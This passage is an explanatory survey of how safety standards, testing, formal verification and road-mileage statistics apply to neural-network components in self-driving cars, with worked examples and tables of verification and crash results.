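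Engineers can still write partial specifications. One useful kind is an invariance, which requires the output to stay the same when the input changes in a particular way. If *F* is the detector, *I* an image and *g* a shift of one pixel to the right, the requirement is *F*(*g*(*I*)) = *F*(*I*). Requirements for added snow or dimmer light can be written in the same form. Such a rule covers every possible image, unlike a collection of examples, but it doesn't specify which images contain a pedestrian.

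By contrast, Salay and Czarnecki think engineers could fully specify "detect obstacles within 10 metres" and program it conventionally, using lidar or radar. They proposed a rule that developers must use ordinary programming wherever it can acceptably meet the safety requirement. Detecting every obstacle is enough for collision avoidance, since pedestrians are obstacles, so a developer who followed the rule would write a separate obstacle detector by hand. This reading of the standard therefore favours some architectures over others.

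Next, engineers divide the design into software units that are small, simple and readable. Of the 75 software techniques that Salay and colleagues counted in Part 6, 34 apply to units. About 40% of those, such as the rule against reusing a variable name, are meaningless for a learned component. The follow-up study estimated how much evidence would be lost, giving double weight to methods the standard highly recommends. With a complete specification but an unreadable implementation, 97% of the testing methods remain usable, but only 26% of the verification methods, such as inspection and walk-throughs. With a readable implementation but no specification, about half of each remain usable. A neural pedestrian detector has neither a complete specification nor a readable implementation, and the study gives no figure for that case.

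An end-to-end system has no separate software units. Researchers may find groups of neurons that seem to have distinct jobs, but retraining on slightly different data can rearrange them. Salay and colleagues therefore recommended that ISO 26262 allow machine learning only inside components, and they assumed this use when calculating both of their percentages.

Unit tests check each unit against its specification. For the detector, that means testing the partial rules and then comparing the network's outputs with human labels on a set of images. Programmers can correct hand-written code until it passes every known test, but a trained network normally gets some test images wrong, and retraining it to correct one can introduce errors on others. The standard accepts a very low failure rate in hardware, where random breakdowns are unavoidable, but not in software. Salay and Czarnecki read it as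 requiring a careful assessment of every failed test at every ASIL.

### Why full code coverage says almost nothing

Code coverage shows whether the tests have run all of the software. Suppose a hand-written planner contains the rule "if there is an obstacle ahead and the gap is closing, brake". If every test uses an empty road, the braking instruction never runs, and the coverage report lists it as untested. ISO 26262 lists three coverage measures. Statement coverage counts the instructions that ran, and branch coverage counts the outcomes of each decision. The strictest, modified condition/decision coverage, requires tests showing that each condition can change the decision by itself.

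A neural network has no separate braking instruction that a test could miss. The computer multiplies inputs by weights, adds the results, applies a fixed function and repeats this for each layer. It runs the same code for an empty road as for a road with a child in it. *DeepXplore* (2017) reports 100% code coverage for each of three driving networks after running ten randomly chosen images through them. A network with random weights would get the same score, even though it couldn't drive.

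*DeepXplore* proposed counting neurons instead, treating a neuron as covered if its output passes a chosen threshold for at least one test image. By this measure, the same ten images covered only 2.5% to 3.9% of the neurons in the driving networks. But *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) reached full neuron coverage of a small digit-reading network with just two images, which still left errors undetected.

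*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) cites experiments that found no significant correlation between neural coverage measures and a network's accuracy or its robustness to attack. Its more basic objection is that high coverage means the tests activate the features the network learned in training, so the tests may share the training set's gaps. Coverage can be complete even if neither set includes children stepping out from behind vans. Work on better measures continues, but *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) concludes that a leading one, NLC, isn't a coverage criterion. Its values have no upper limit, so testers can never say that they have covered everything.

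Integration testing checks how separately tested units work together. When a detector passes labelled boxes to a planner, a tester can add a false box or remove a real one and see how the planner responds. In a jointly trained network, the values passed between layers are unlabelled, so a tester can't tell whether any of them is wrong. Unless the network also has readable intermediate outputs, integration testing amounts to testing the whole driving function.

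### Five causes of the difficulty

The requirements for a learned detector exist mostly as labelled images instead of a specification. Training can't double as verification, because it adjusts the network to fit those same images. The data set is also incomplete, and the most dangerous scenes are often rare in it. A large collection of street images may contain very few children emerging from behind vans. Streets also change, so a data set that once represented a city well can become out of date.

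Engineers also cannot trace a requirement to particular weights in a neural network. In hand-written software, a reviewer can trace "brake for pedestrians" to particular functions and back. In a network, each weight can affect the response to many different scenes, and nobody can identify the ones that implement the requirement. Retraining on the same data can also produce different weights, which makes it difficult to reuse an earlier safety assessment. Salay and Czarnecki also exclude from the safety evidence any explanation that a network has learned to give by imitating how a person might justify the answer.

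Networks can also react strongly to small changes in their input. *DeepXplore* started from 2,000 road images, changed only the lighting, and found between 1,720 and 1,930 images for each driving network on which the networks gave conflicting outputs. The method searches deliberately for such images, and the networks are from 2017, so the counts don't measure how often this happens on the road. But because such images exist, one successful test is weak evidence about a nearly identical scene. For a hand-coded speed limit, a tester can try values just above and below the threshold and reason about the rest. For a network, a mathematical proof can sometimes cover a small region around one image.

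When a scene is unlike anything in the training data, the network still produces an output, which may give no sign of being unreliable. Engineers can prepare for variations they foresee, for instance by adding artificial snow to labelled pictures. For variations they have not foreseen, Salay and Czarnecki suggest detecting unfamiliar inputs while the car drives and switching to an emergency fallback. In *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), Skoglund, Warg and colleagues study a network that estimates battery charge and likewise conclude that such systems typically need a robust fallback as well as suitable tests.

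Imitation learning adds the risk of misleading correlations. In recordings of human driving, a car that is slowing usually keeps slowing, so a network that receives the car's recent speed along with the camera images can predict the driver's next action quite well by continuing whatever the car was already doing. It would score well on more recordings, where the same pattern holds, but on the road it might fail to start braking for a child because the car isn't already slowing. Salay and Czarnecki proposed two relevant requirements. Developers would have to show that the features a network uses are causally related to its output, and analyse why each test passed or failed. Both requirements depend on being able to interpret the network.

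### What later standards have repaired

ISO 21448, which covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), addresses the narrow definition of a hazard. It includes functional insufficiencies, where nothing has broken but the system doesn't perform well enough, and the triggering conditions that expose them. If low sun makes the detector miss a child, engineers can analyse that as a hazard without first proving a malfunction.

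Abbaspour and colleagues at Qualcomm give the example of a Level 2 car that offers hands-off driving only on motorways. On an ordinary road beside a motorway, the software wrongly places the car on the motorway and offers the function, and the driver accepts. The event rates S2, E2 and C2, which adds up to six, so under ISO 26262 it is only QM. Under ISO 21448, the team must still assess the remaining risk because severity and controllability are both above zero. Abbaspour and colleagues warn that engineers often treat QM components as harmless and skip this analysis.

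ISO 21448 barely addresses the software level. Salay and Czarnecki noted in 2018, when it was still a draft, that it had no counterpart to Part 6 of ISO 26262, which covers software development. According to *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026), neither standard explicitly mentions deep neural networks.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, fills part of that gap. It covers safety-related systems that use AI in series-production road vehicles, except mopeds (ISO, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, 2024). It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which is less settled than a full international standard. According to Skoglund and colleagues, ISO/PAS 8800 applies to the trained model, while ISO 26262 still applies to the conventional software that prepares the model's input or processes its output, and to the vehicle function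 as a whole.

The main fix in ISO/PAS 8800 is to how requirements are specified. It calls for a link in both directions between each AI safety requirement and the matching data requirements. If the detector must recognise half-hidden children, the data requirements must call for images of them, and a reviewer can check whether the developer collected enough. This lets reviewers trace the safety requirement to the data, even though nobody can trace it to particular weights. The document also sets out safety analysis of the data set, monitoring in operation, and re-approval of a modified AI system before it goes back into use.

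Abbaspour and colleagues show what the resulting requirements could look like for software that checks whether a car is inside its operational design domain. The software must lose less than 1% accuracy when the satellite position is off by 5 metres, and its accuracy may vary by no more than 2% between urban, suburban and rural areas. If its confidence falls below 0.80, the car must start moving to a safe state within 100 milliseconds. Engineers can test all these requirements without interpreting the network's internal workings.

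The numbers still need justifying. One requirement is at least 99% correct classifications and no more than one false classification in ten hours. The software must compute its confidence at least five times a second. If it also classifies at that rate, it makes 180,000 classifications in ten hours, so the first limit would allow 1,800 errors while the second allows one. The paper presents the exercise as a proof of concept, but it shows that a measurable requirement can easily look more rigorous than it is.

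ISO/PAS 8800 is also fairly general. It concentrates on machine learning but, according to ISO, not on the details of specific methods such as deep neural networks. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026), which examines large language models in vehicles, finds the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete for that use. For instance, ISO/PAS 8800 has only a few short sections on value alignment, the problem of making a model's behaviour match what people want from it.

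Two other documents cover the safety argument for the whole vehicle. ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, is a technical specification for automated driving at Levels 3 and 4. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) describes it as combining the principles of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for vehicles in which the driver is no longer the safety fallback, and as treating AI algorithms as software components that need their own safety documents and validation. UL 4600, an American standard, is organised around the safety case. It doesn't prescribe a design or a fixed set of techniques, but it requires rigorous justification for each safety claim and lists problems specific to neural networks, including their vulnerability to deliberately altered inputs. Developers can choose evidence that suits their design, so UL 4600 is easier to reconcile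 with an end-to-end system than Part 6 of ISO 26262 is.

Two of the problems from 2017 remain largely open. ISO 26262 still has its old list of software techniques, and there is no settled way to apply its component-based approach to a system that is a single network. UL's *What to expect with version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) forecast a third edition in 2027 that would tailor Part 6 to machine learning. ISO has listed Part 7 of the new edition as a working draft. A project on methods and metrics for evaluating AI safety in road vehicles began only on 2 June 2026, according to DIN, the German standards body. Chen and colleagues, one of whom works for the end-to-end developer Wayve, say that developers of end-to-end systems can't easily rely on standards alone, because too few validated ones exist.

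### Are any of these standards legally required?

None of the five standards is itself a legal requirement under the UN, EU and American rules described earlier. A manufacturer can cite compliance with them as evidence in its safety case, and an authority may find a familiar standard easier to assess than a new argument. But compliance doesn't guarantee approval, and a manufacturer can try to show safety in another way.

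That could change, since governments can refer to a standard in legislation. ISO's notice on the draft of ISO/PAS 8800 mentions possible references in national regulations. A carmaker can also make ISO 26262 binding on a supplier by contract. After a crash, a company that departed from the standards may have to explain why. An end-to-end developer is legally free not to follow Part 6, but it then has to persuade the authority, its customers and possibly a court that its own evidence is as good.

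### Adapting hazard analysis to end-to-end systems

Some researchers have tried to make established hazard analysis methods work on end-to-end systems. *HySAFE-AI* (Pitale, Frtunikj and colleagues, 2025), written by a team at the chipmaker Nvidia, adapts two of them, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and fault tree analysis. In FMEA, engineers list how each component could fail and score each failure from 1 to 10 for how severe it is, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect. They multiply the three scores to decide what to fix first. In fault tree analysis, they start from an accident and work backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it.

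A conventional fault tree would show an end-to-end network as a single box. *HySAFE-AI* divides the network into parts, such as an encoder that compresses the camera images, a denoiser that refines the compressed picture of the scene, and a trajectory planner. Its case study is a reference design that combines GAIA-2 and GenAD, two published models that generate driving video. For each part, the paper translates the usual FMEA prompts into failures of AI models. "Incorrect value", for example, becomes a hallucination, such as a pedestrian who isn't there.

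The highest scores went to phantom objects caused by reducing the network's numerical precision to fit it onto a car's computer, and to wrong forecasts of how other road users will move. The team then added a monitor that estimates the network's uncertainty, an evaluator that uses rules and physics to reject trajectories, and an arbitrator that chooses among those that pass. It also proposed changes to the training and the data. The table shows four of the eight failures, with scores before and after these measures.

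| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom pedestrian caused by reduced precision | 9 | 7 | 4, then 1 | 252, then 63 |
| Wrong forecast of other road users' movements | 9 | 7 | 4, then 1 | 252, then 63 |
| Outdated training data, for example without e-scooters | 9 | 6 | 4, then 1 | 216, then 54 |
| Physically impossible trajectory | 10 | 5 | 3, then 1 | 150, then 50 |

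All of the improvement comes from lowering the detection score to 1, the best possible value. The scores are expert judgements, and the team ran no experiment to show that the monitor would catch phantom pedestrians so reliably. The analysis therefore can't show that the risk fell by three-quarters, though it is useful as a list of possible failures and places to add checks. The list is partial, as Pitale and colleagues acknowledge. For instance, it includes phantom pedestrians but not real pedestrians whom the network misses. The team adds that the extra checks need computing time, which could delay the car's reactions.

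*UniSTPA* (Kou, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) builds on a different method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). STPA treats a system as control loops and looks for unsafe control actions, such as a braking command that is missing, wrong, badly timed or too short. Such actions can occur even when no part has failed. *UniSTPA* extends the search across five stages of a system's life, from planning which scenes to collect, through data preparation, training and verification, to use on the road. It also examines the perception, navigation, and prediction and planning parts inside the model.

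The case study is a Level 3 motorway driving function. The team defined four kinds of loss and six hazards, and reported 14 representative unsafe control actions, 11 of which arise before deployment. In one, training leaves the perception part poor at detecting small objects on the road, such as debris. The possible causes are too few examples, poor labels and a network design that doesn't pick out small moving targets well. The team therefore required a dedicated data set with labelling standards, and a change to the network. In another, developers optimise the model too heavily for efficient cruising, at the expense of safe merging. A fault tree that starts with broken parts would be unlikely to find this error.

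Kou and colleagues say that ordinary STPA, applied only to the car in operation, would have missed most of these problems. This is plausible, since many of them arise during development, but the team reports no conventional analysis of the same system. Many of the requirements lack numbers. One specifies "high-sensitivity" monitoring of the operational design domain, and a tester couldn't tell whether a system had met it. The team lists measurable safety indices, software tools and alignment with ISO/PAS 8800 as future work.

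Both methods work best on networks with some visible structure. *UniSTPA* is limited to end-to-end systems that keep separate modules with explicit interfaces, and *HySAFE-AI* requires access to the model's internal architecture. For a network that outputs only a path, engineers could still analyse the data, the tests and the deployment, but they would have to treat the model as a black box again. Both teams finish by adding monitors around the learned driver, so in these two studies, hazard analysis of an end-to-end system led to a hybrid design.

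## How much can be proved mathematically about a driving network?

A road test or a simulation shows what a network does with one input at a time. Formal verification, which means proving a property mathematically, can cover infinitely many inputs at once. An engineer specifies a set of inputs *X* and a set of safe outputs *S*. A program called a verifier then tries to prove that the network's output lies in *S* for every input in *X*. If the property is false, the verifier may find a counterexample, an input in *X* with an unsafe output. The verifier may also run out of time, which leaves the question open.

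For a steering network, *X* might contain every image that differs from a given photograph by at most 1% in each pixel, and *S* every steering angle within half a degree of the network's output for that photograph. Verifiers can now prove properties like this for some networks with more than a hundred million parameters. But the properties are narrow and don't include braking for every pedestrian.

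### A proof about two neurons

A very small network is enough to show why such proofs are hard. It has one input, *x*, which lies between 0.4 and 0.6, two neurons and one output:

- *h*₁ = max(0, 2*x* − 1)
- *h*₂ = max(0, 1 − 2*x*)
- *y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂

A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is the function max(0, *z*), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose safety requires *y* ≤ 0.3.

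The simplest method, interval bounds, tracks the lowest and highest possible values at each step. Since 2*x* − 1 lies between −0.2 and 0.2, *h*₁ lies between 0 and 0.2, and so does *h*₂. Adding the two maximums gives *y* ≤ 0.4, which is too loose to prove *y* ≤ 0.3, even though the property is true. *h*₁ reaches 0.2 only when *x* is 0.6, and *h*₂ is then zero. The interval method misses this because it ignores that both neurons depend on the same *x*.

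Splitting the problem into two cases by the sign of 2*x* − 1 solves it. If 2*x* − 1 is zero or more, then *h*₂ = 0 and *y* = 2*x* − 1, which is at most 0.2. If it is negative, then *h*₁ = 0 and *y* = 1 − 2*x*, which is also at most 0.2. These cases cover every possible *x*, so *y* is always at most 0.2.

In this example, one split determined the state of both neurons, because one is active exactly when the other is inactive. In general, each ReLU can be active or inactive independently, so *n* of them can require 2ⁿ cases. Ten neurons give 1,024 cases, and 300 give about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

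Verifiers can often avoid splitting by using linear bound propagation, which replaces fixed limits with sloping lines. For *z* between −0.2 and 0.2, max(0, *z*) never rises above the line 0.5*z* + 0.1. This gives *h*₁ ≤ *x* − 0.4 and *h*₂ ≤ 0.6 − *x*. Adding the two cancels *x* and gives *y* ≤ 0.2 without a split. In a deep network, the small gaps between the lines and the true functions build up from layer to layer, so the verifier usually still has to split some cases.

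### From Reluplex to current verifiers

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means no known algorithm stays fast on every case as the problem grows. Their method extends simplex, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear inequalities. It lets some ReLU equations be violated temporarily, repairs them one by one, and splits into cases only on neurons that keep needing repair. Splitting on about 10% of the neurons often settled the rest.

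The team tested Reluplex on 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft. Earlier specialised tools had managed only 10 to 20 neurons in a single layer. One property required the network's score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a threshold when the other aircraft was distant and much slower. Reluplex proved this for 41 networks, which took about four and a half days of computing and 1.5 million splits, and ran out of time on the other four. A related property was false for 35 networks, but closer examination showed that their behaviour was acceptable and the specification was too strict.

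Verifiers have since become much faster. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the best tools combine linear bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound. The verifier computes a bound, splits the problem into branches if the bound is too loose, and drops each branch once that branch is proved. Three tools solved all 186 of the competition's ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. The table shows how the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, did on these problems and on some closer to driving.

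| Network | Adjustable numbers | Property | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Correct advice over ranges of five inputs | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Same label after changes to between one and all 150,528 pixel values | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Cut-down YOLO object detector | Far fewer than the original | At least one box still finds the same object in a slightly altered image | 66 | 0 | 6 |
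| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Same sign after small pixel changes | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Same label after very small pixel changes | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved every problem for the largest network but left 77 unsolved for transformers nearly 2,000 times smaller. Difficulty also depends on the types of layer, the training method and how much the input may vary. In the 45 traffic-sign problems, α,β-CROWN found an altered image that the network misread in 36 and could not prove the network safe in the other nine.

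An authority that accepts a proof also has to trust the program that produced it. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but the benchmark's designers had removed most of the false properties, so the benchmark would rarely expose a faulty verifier. On other benchmarks, the organisers penalised ACT ten times for wrong or unsupported answers. Even α,β-CROWN received one penalty, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples. The organisers eventually want tools to produce proofs that can be checked separately.

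Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, so an output very close to a limit could end up on the wrong side of it. A proof about the original network does not automatically apply to a version with reduced numerical precision.

### Proving a steering network between test conditions

In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) applied bound propagation to end-to-end steering in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They used a highway loop and an urban arterial road. The car kept to 20 mph (32 km/h), and the network only steered, using one front camera. For each road, the team trained one network in clear conditions only and another in clear conditions, fog, night and low sun. The networks have between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLUs. The team kept them small because larger networks take more computation to verify, and trained each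 one to copy a larger network, which the team did not try to verify.

To define the set of inputs, the team captured pairs of images from exactly the same camera position, for example one clear and one foggy, and blended them:

*x*(*s*) = *x*(clear) + *s* × (*x*(fog) − *x*(clear)), with *s* between 0 and 1

At *s* = 0 the image is clear, at *s* = 1 it has full fog, and at *s* = 0.5 every pixel is halfway between the two. The set of images depends on one number instead of thousands of pixels, which makes it possible to compute useful bounds.

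The lane's width sets the safety limit. A car 2.164 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.668 metres to spare on each side. At this speed, a constant steering error of about 0.84 degrees would use up that margin in 1.85 seconds. The verifier therefore has to show that fog, night or low sun changes the network's steering by no more than 0.84 degrees on average along the route, compared with its steering in clear conditions. The strength *s* may take a different value at each position.

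The team used CROWN, a basic form of linear bound propagation. They split the range of *s* at each position into 16 pieces, bounded each piece separately and kept the worst result. With only four pieces, one of the bounds was 7% above the limit. Each calculation took a few minutes on one graphics processor. The calculation for the arterial road covered 133 positions. Testing every combination of just ten strengths per position there would take 10¹³³ tests.

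The team also drove each network three times in each condition. The table leaves out clear conditions, where the calculated change is zero by definition.

| Road and training | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear only | Proved; stayed in lane | Not proved; left lane | Not proved; left lane |
| Highway, all conditions | Proved; stayed in lane | Proved; stayed in lane | Proved; stayed in lane |
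| Arterial, clear only | Not proved; left lane | Not proved; left lane | Not proved; left lane |
| Arterial, all conditions | Not proved; stayed in lane | Not proved; stayed in lane | Proved; stayed in lane |

The verification results matched the test drives in ten of the twelve cases. In the other two, the verifier rejected a network that drove acceptably. The team found specific patterns of fog and darkness, varying from one position to the next, that pushed the average steering past the limit, so the property was false. The test laps never included such a pattern because their conditions were the same along the whole road.

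The agreement on the highway is weaker evidence than it looks, because the team chose the 1.85-second figure by observing when cars left the lane on that road. But the highway results hold for a fairly wide range of values, and the team used the figure unchanged on the arterial road.

For the clear-only network on the arterial road, full-strength fog changed the steering by an average of 69% of the limit, and full-strength low sun by 37%. The network would have passed in both conditions if the calculation had covered only full strength. At intermediate strengths, the average change rose to 101% of the limit for fog and 187% for low sun. The car left its lane in both conditions during test laps, which Ghalan and colleagues attribute to these intermediate results. But the laps used full strength, so the intermediate images can't have caused the failures. The cause was probably something that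 the average doesn't capture. The team has not yet driven the car at intermediate strengths.

A network can therefore meet the steering limit and still leave its lane. The proof bounds the average steering change for one set of trained weights, at recorded camera positions about 14 metres apart, over blends of two simulated images. It doesn't cover what the camera would show if the car drifted off the recorded path. A blend of a daytime and a night-time image also differs from dusk. The team left out rain because CARLA renders it partly at random. The property doesn't cover braking or other road users. In the one case proved on the arterial road, the car used its entire lane margin during the test laps.

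A proof also has to be repeated after the network is retrained. The team trained sixteen more all-condition networks for the arterial road, and none of them passed a stricter driving test. Bound propagation requires the trained weights, so an outside assessor could check a proof only if the developer shared the weights.

Ghalan and colleagues present the method as a complement to simulation, and their results support that use. The method found weaknesses at strengths nobody had simulated, and engineers can now test them.

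### Production networks are much larger

The largest steering network in that study has about 100,000 ReLUs and processes one small image at a time. A production system may have billions of parameters and combine images from several cameras over several seconds. *LipSSD* (2026), a paper on object detection, concludes that formal verification cannot yet be applied to large detection models and data sets.

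A different technique, randomised smoothing, works with larger detectors by running the network on many noisy copies of each image. But one version needs 2,000 runs for a single detection, and its guarantee covers only small changes to the image.

Transformers, which many recent driving networks use, are especially hard to prove things about. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) computes output bounds for GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, under tiny changes to its inputs. The method needs a safety multiplier, which the paper set at 2 because a smaller value had produced some wrong bounds. With that setting, 450 checks found no errors, but the result is an estimate rather than a proof because the multiplier was chosen by experiment.

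Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them somewhat less accurate. One of the competition's networks, trained in this way to sort small photographs into ten classes, labels 84% of test images correctly. α,β-CROWN could prove for only 66% of the test images that the network would still give the correct label after any very small change to the pixels. Even without the proof requirement, 84% accuracy on ten classes is far too low for driving.

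### No formula for a pedestrian

The second obstacle is defining the inputs, and faster verifiers would not remove it. To prove that a car brakes for pedestrians, an engineer has to define the set of all images with a pedestrian in the car's path. The earlier description by legs and heads can't do this. Salay and Czarnecki call this difficulty the grounding problem. *CAMUS* (2019) points out that every grid of pixel values is technically an image, but few make sense, and nobody can describe which ones do.

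This is why so many of the competition's problems concern small changes to a given picture. A person has already labelled the picture, so the engineer doesn't need to define its contents. The resulting proof covers one pedestrian in one scene with slightly altered pixels, but not the same pedestrian one step to the left.

Researchers have tried to work around this problem by using software to define objects such as pedestrians. *CAMUS* proposes including a simulator in the proof, so that a pedestrian is defined as whatever the simulator draws when its settings specify one. *Generate and Verify* (2020) uses a trained image generator in a similar way. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the generator can turn it into a picture for engineers to inspect.

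The 2026 competition included a problem of this kind. A generator produces a camera image from five numbers, one that sets the distance to the vehicle ahead and four that vary the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the image, and the verifier checks whether the estimate is close enough. α,β-CROWN proved 8 of the 21 properties and refuted 12, on networks with up to 68 million parameters. Having only five inputs makes verification much easier. But the proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so it doesn't cover wheelchair users if the generator never draws them.

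*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) uses a second network to define what counts as, for example, a stop sign. Engineers train this network to recognise stop signs, and the verifier tries to prove that the driving network brakes whenever the second network detects one. The paper suggests that regulators could supply such reference networks, which would give every developer the same definition. But if both networks missed a sign, the car could fail to stop without violating the property.

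In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019), Cheng, Huang and colleagues tried to address both the size of the network and the difficulty of defining a property of the scene. They studied an Audi network that turns camera images into the next point and direction for the car to follow. They trained an additional component to recognise a scene property from values near the network's output, and limited the proof by making assumptions about the values that reach the final layers. This makes the calculation much smaller, but the result depends on those assumptions and on how well the added component recognises the property.

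### Do these gaps favour smaller modules?

A learned planner that receives a list of objects has inputs much like those of ACAS Xu. An engineer can write "pedestrian 12 metres ahead, moving towards the lane at 2 metres a second" as a few ranges of numbers, and define a safe output as a trajectory that stops in time. The network can be fairly small, and the engineer doesn't have to define a pedestrian in pixels.

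Engineers can combine proofs about separate parts of a driving system. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes assume-guarantee reasoning, in which perception guarantees that its errors stay within a limit and the planner guarantees safe behaviour as long as they do. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) derives the conditions the network must satisfy from the safety property of the whole system. A neural-network verifier checks those conditions, and a general theorem prover handles the rest of the proof. Explicit driving rules suit this approach better than a learned planner because they are already close to mathematical form.

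The perception module benefits much less from dividing the system. Its input is still images, and a guarantee such as "reports every pedestrian to within half a metre" requires the missing definition. The division confines that problem to perception but does not solve it.

One advantage of an end-to-end system is that its output is easy to specify. *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) notes that correct vision is hard to define in general, but that engineers can state useful properties once they know how the car has to use the images. The steering study needed no definition of a lane marking. However, it compared each network's steering with that network's own steering in clear conditions, so the proof could not show that the steering in clear conditions was right.

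In the case of the child behind the van, a proof about a modular planner could show that the car brakes hard enough once her bounding box appears on the list of detected objects. Testing would still be needed to show whether the box appears in time.

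## How much can testing and road mileage show?

When no proof is available, a developer can drive the car and count what goes wrong. This works well for common events such as dented bumpers. Deaths are much harder to count, because human drivers in the United States average about 90 million miles per death.

### How many miles without a death?

Suppose a car is involved in deaths at a constant but unknown rate of *r* per mile, and that the deaths are independent of each other. The chance of seeing none in *m* miles is e^(−*rm*). To get a 95% upper bound, an assessor looks for the rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

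e^(−*rm*) = 0.05, so *rm* = ln 20 ≈ 3, and *r* ≈ 3/*m*

In 2013, the American road death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. If its rate were higher, the chance of such a record would be less than 5%. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

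The distance has hardly changed since. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities And Fatality Rate* (2026) puts the fatality rate for 2025 at 1.10, down from a peak of 1.38 in 2021, which makes the distance 272 million miles. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, from November 2026, gives a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, which would raise the distance to 294 million miles. But the rate is usually lower in the first half of a year, so the full-year figure for 2025 is the better match.

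The EU regulation gives one death in ten million hours as an example criterion. Under the same rule, showing that a system meets it would require 30 million hours of driving without a death. The 1,500-car fleet considered earlier would take about four and a half years to drive that long.

### Why an improvement is harder to show

Even a good system could easily fail the test of driving 272 million miles without a death. A system exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths over that distance and have a 5% chance of none. The chance of no deaths would be 9% for a system that is 20% safer and 55% for one that is 80% safer. One death raises the distance needed to about 431 million miles.

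Showing that a system is better than human drivers, and not merely no worse, means telling two rates apart. If *h* is the human rate and *a* the system's rate, Kalra and Paddock's formula for the distance is

*n* = *a* × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (*h* − *a*))²

The value 1.645 limits to 5% the risk of declaring an improvement that doesn't exist, and 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting one that does. For a 20% improvement on the 2025 rate, *n* is about 11.2 billion miles. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 124 deaths and the system about 99. Chance alone moves a count of 99 by about 10 either way, so a gap of 25 is just large enough to be convincing. Over 272 million miles, the expected counts are 3 and 2.4, which are too close to tell apart. Halving the improvement roughly quadruples the distance needed. For a 5% improvement, Kalra and Paddock calculated 215 billion miles.

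Less serious events need far fewer miles. The table gives Kalra and Paddock's results, based on rates for 2013.

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles with no events to show a rate no higher | Miles to show a 20% improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

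These calculations assume that the assessor knows nothing about the car except its mileage. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a system-safety mailing list, a researcher who reworked the problem objects that nobody would build such a vehicle without first taking many precautions. It is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence those precautions already justify.

A simplified example shows how much the result depends on the assessor's initial confidence. Suppose a system either has the same death rate as human drivers or is eleven times safer, at one death per billion miles. After 100 million miles without a death, an assessor who was initially 90% sure that the system was the safer kind will be 96% sure, while one who started at 50% will be only 73% sure. The researcher concludes that strong claims remain hard to prove even with this kind of reasoning.

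### Waymo's record

Waymo has the largest published record of driverless operation. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, mostly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human-driven passenger vehicles on surface streets in the same areas, giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It counts every crash in which its car hit something or was hit, regardless of fault, unless the car was properly parked.

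| Crash outcome | Waymo crashes (approximate) | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Injury in a crash with a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84% to 97% |

Waymo shows its own intervals as error bars on graphs. The intervals in the table come from the crash counts and treat the human rate as exact, so they are slightly too narrow.

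More miles have narrowed the uncertainty without changing the result much. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, found 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than the human benchmark over 56.7 million miles, with an interval of 87% to 99%. With nearly five times the mileage, the reduction is still 96%, and the same rough method gives an interval of 94% to 98%.

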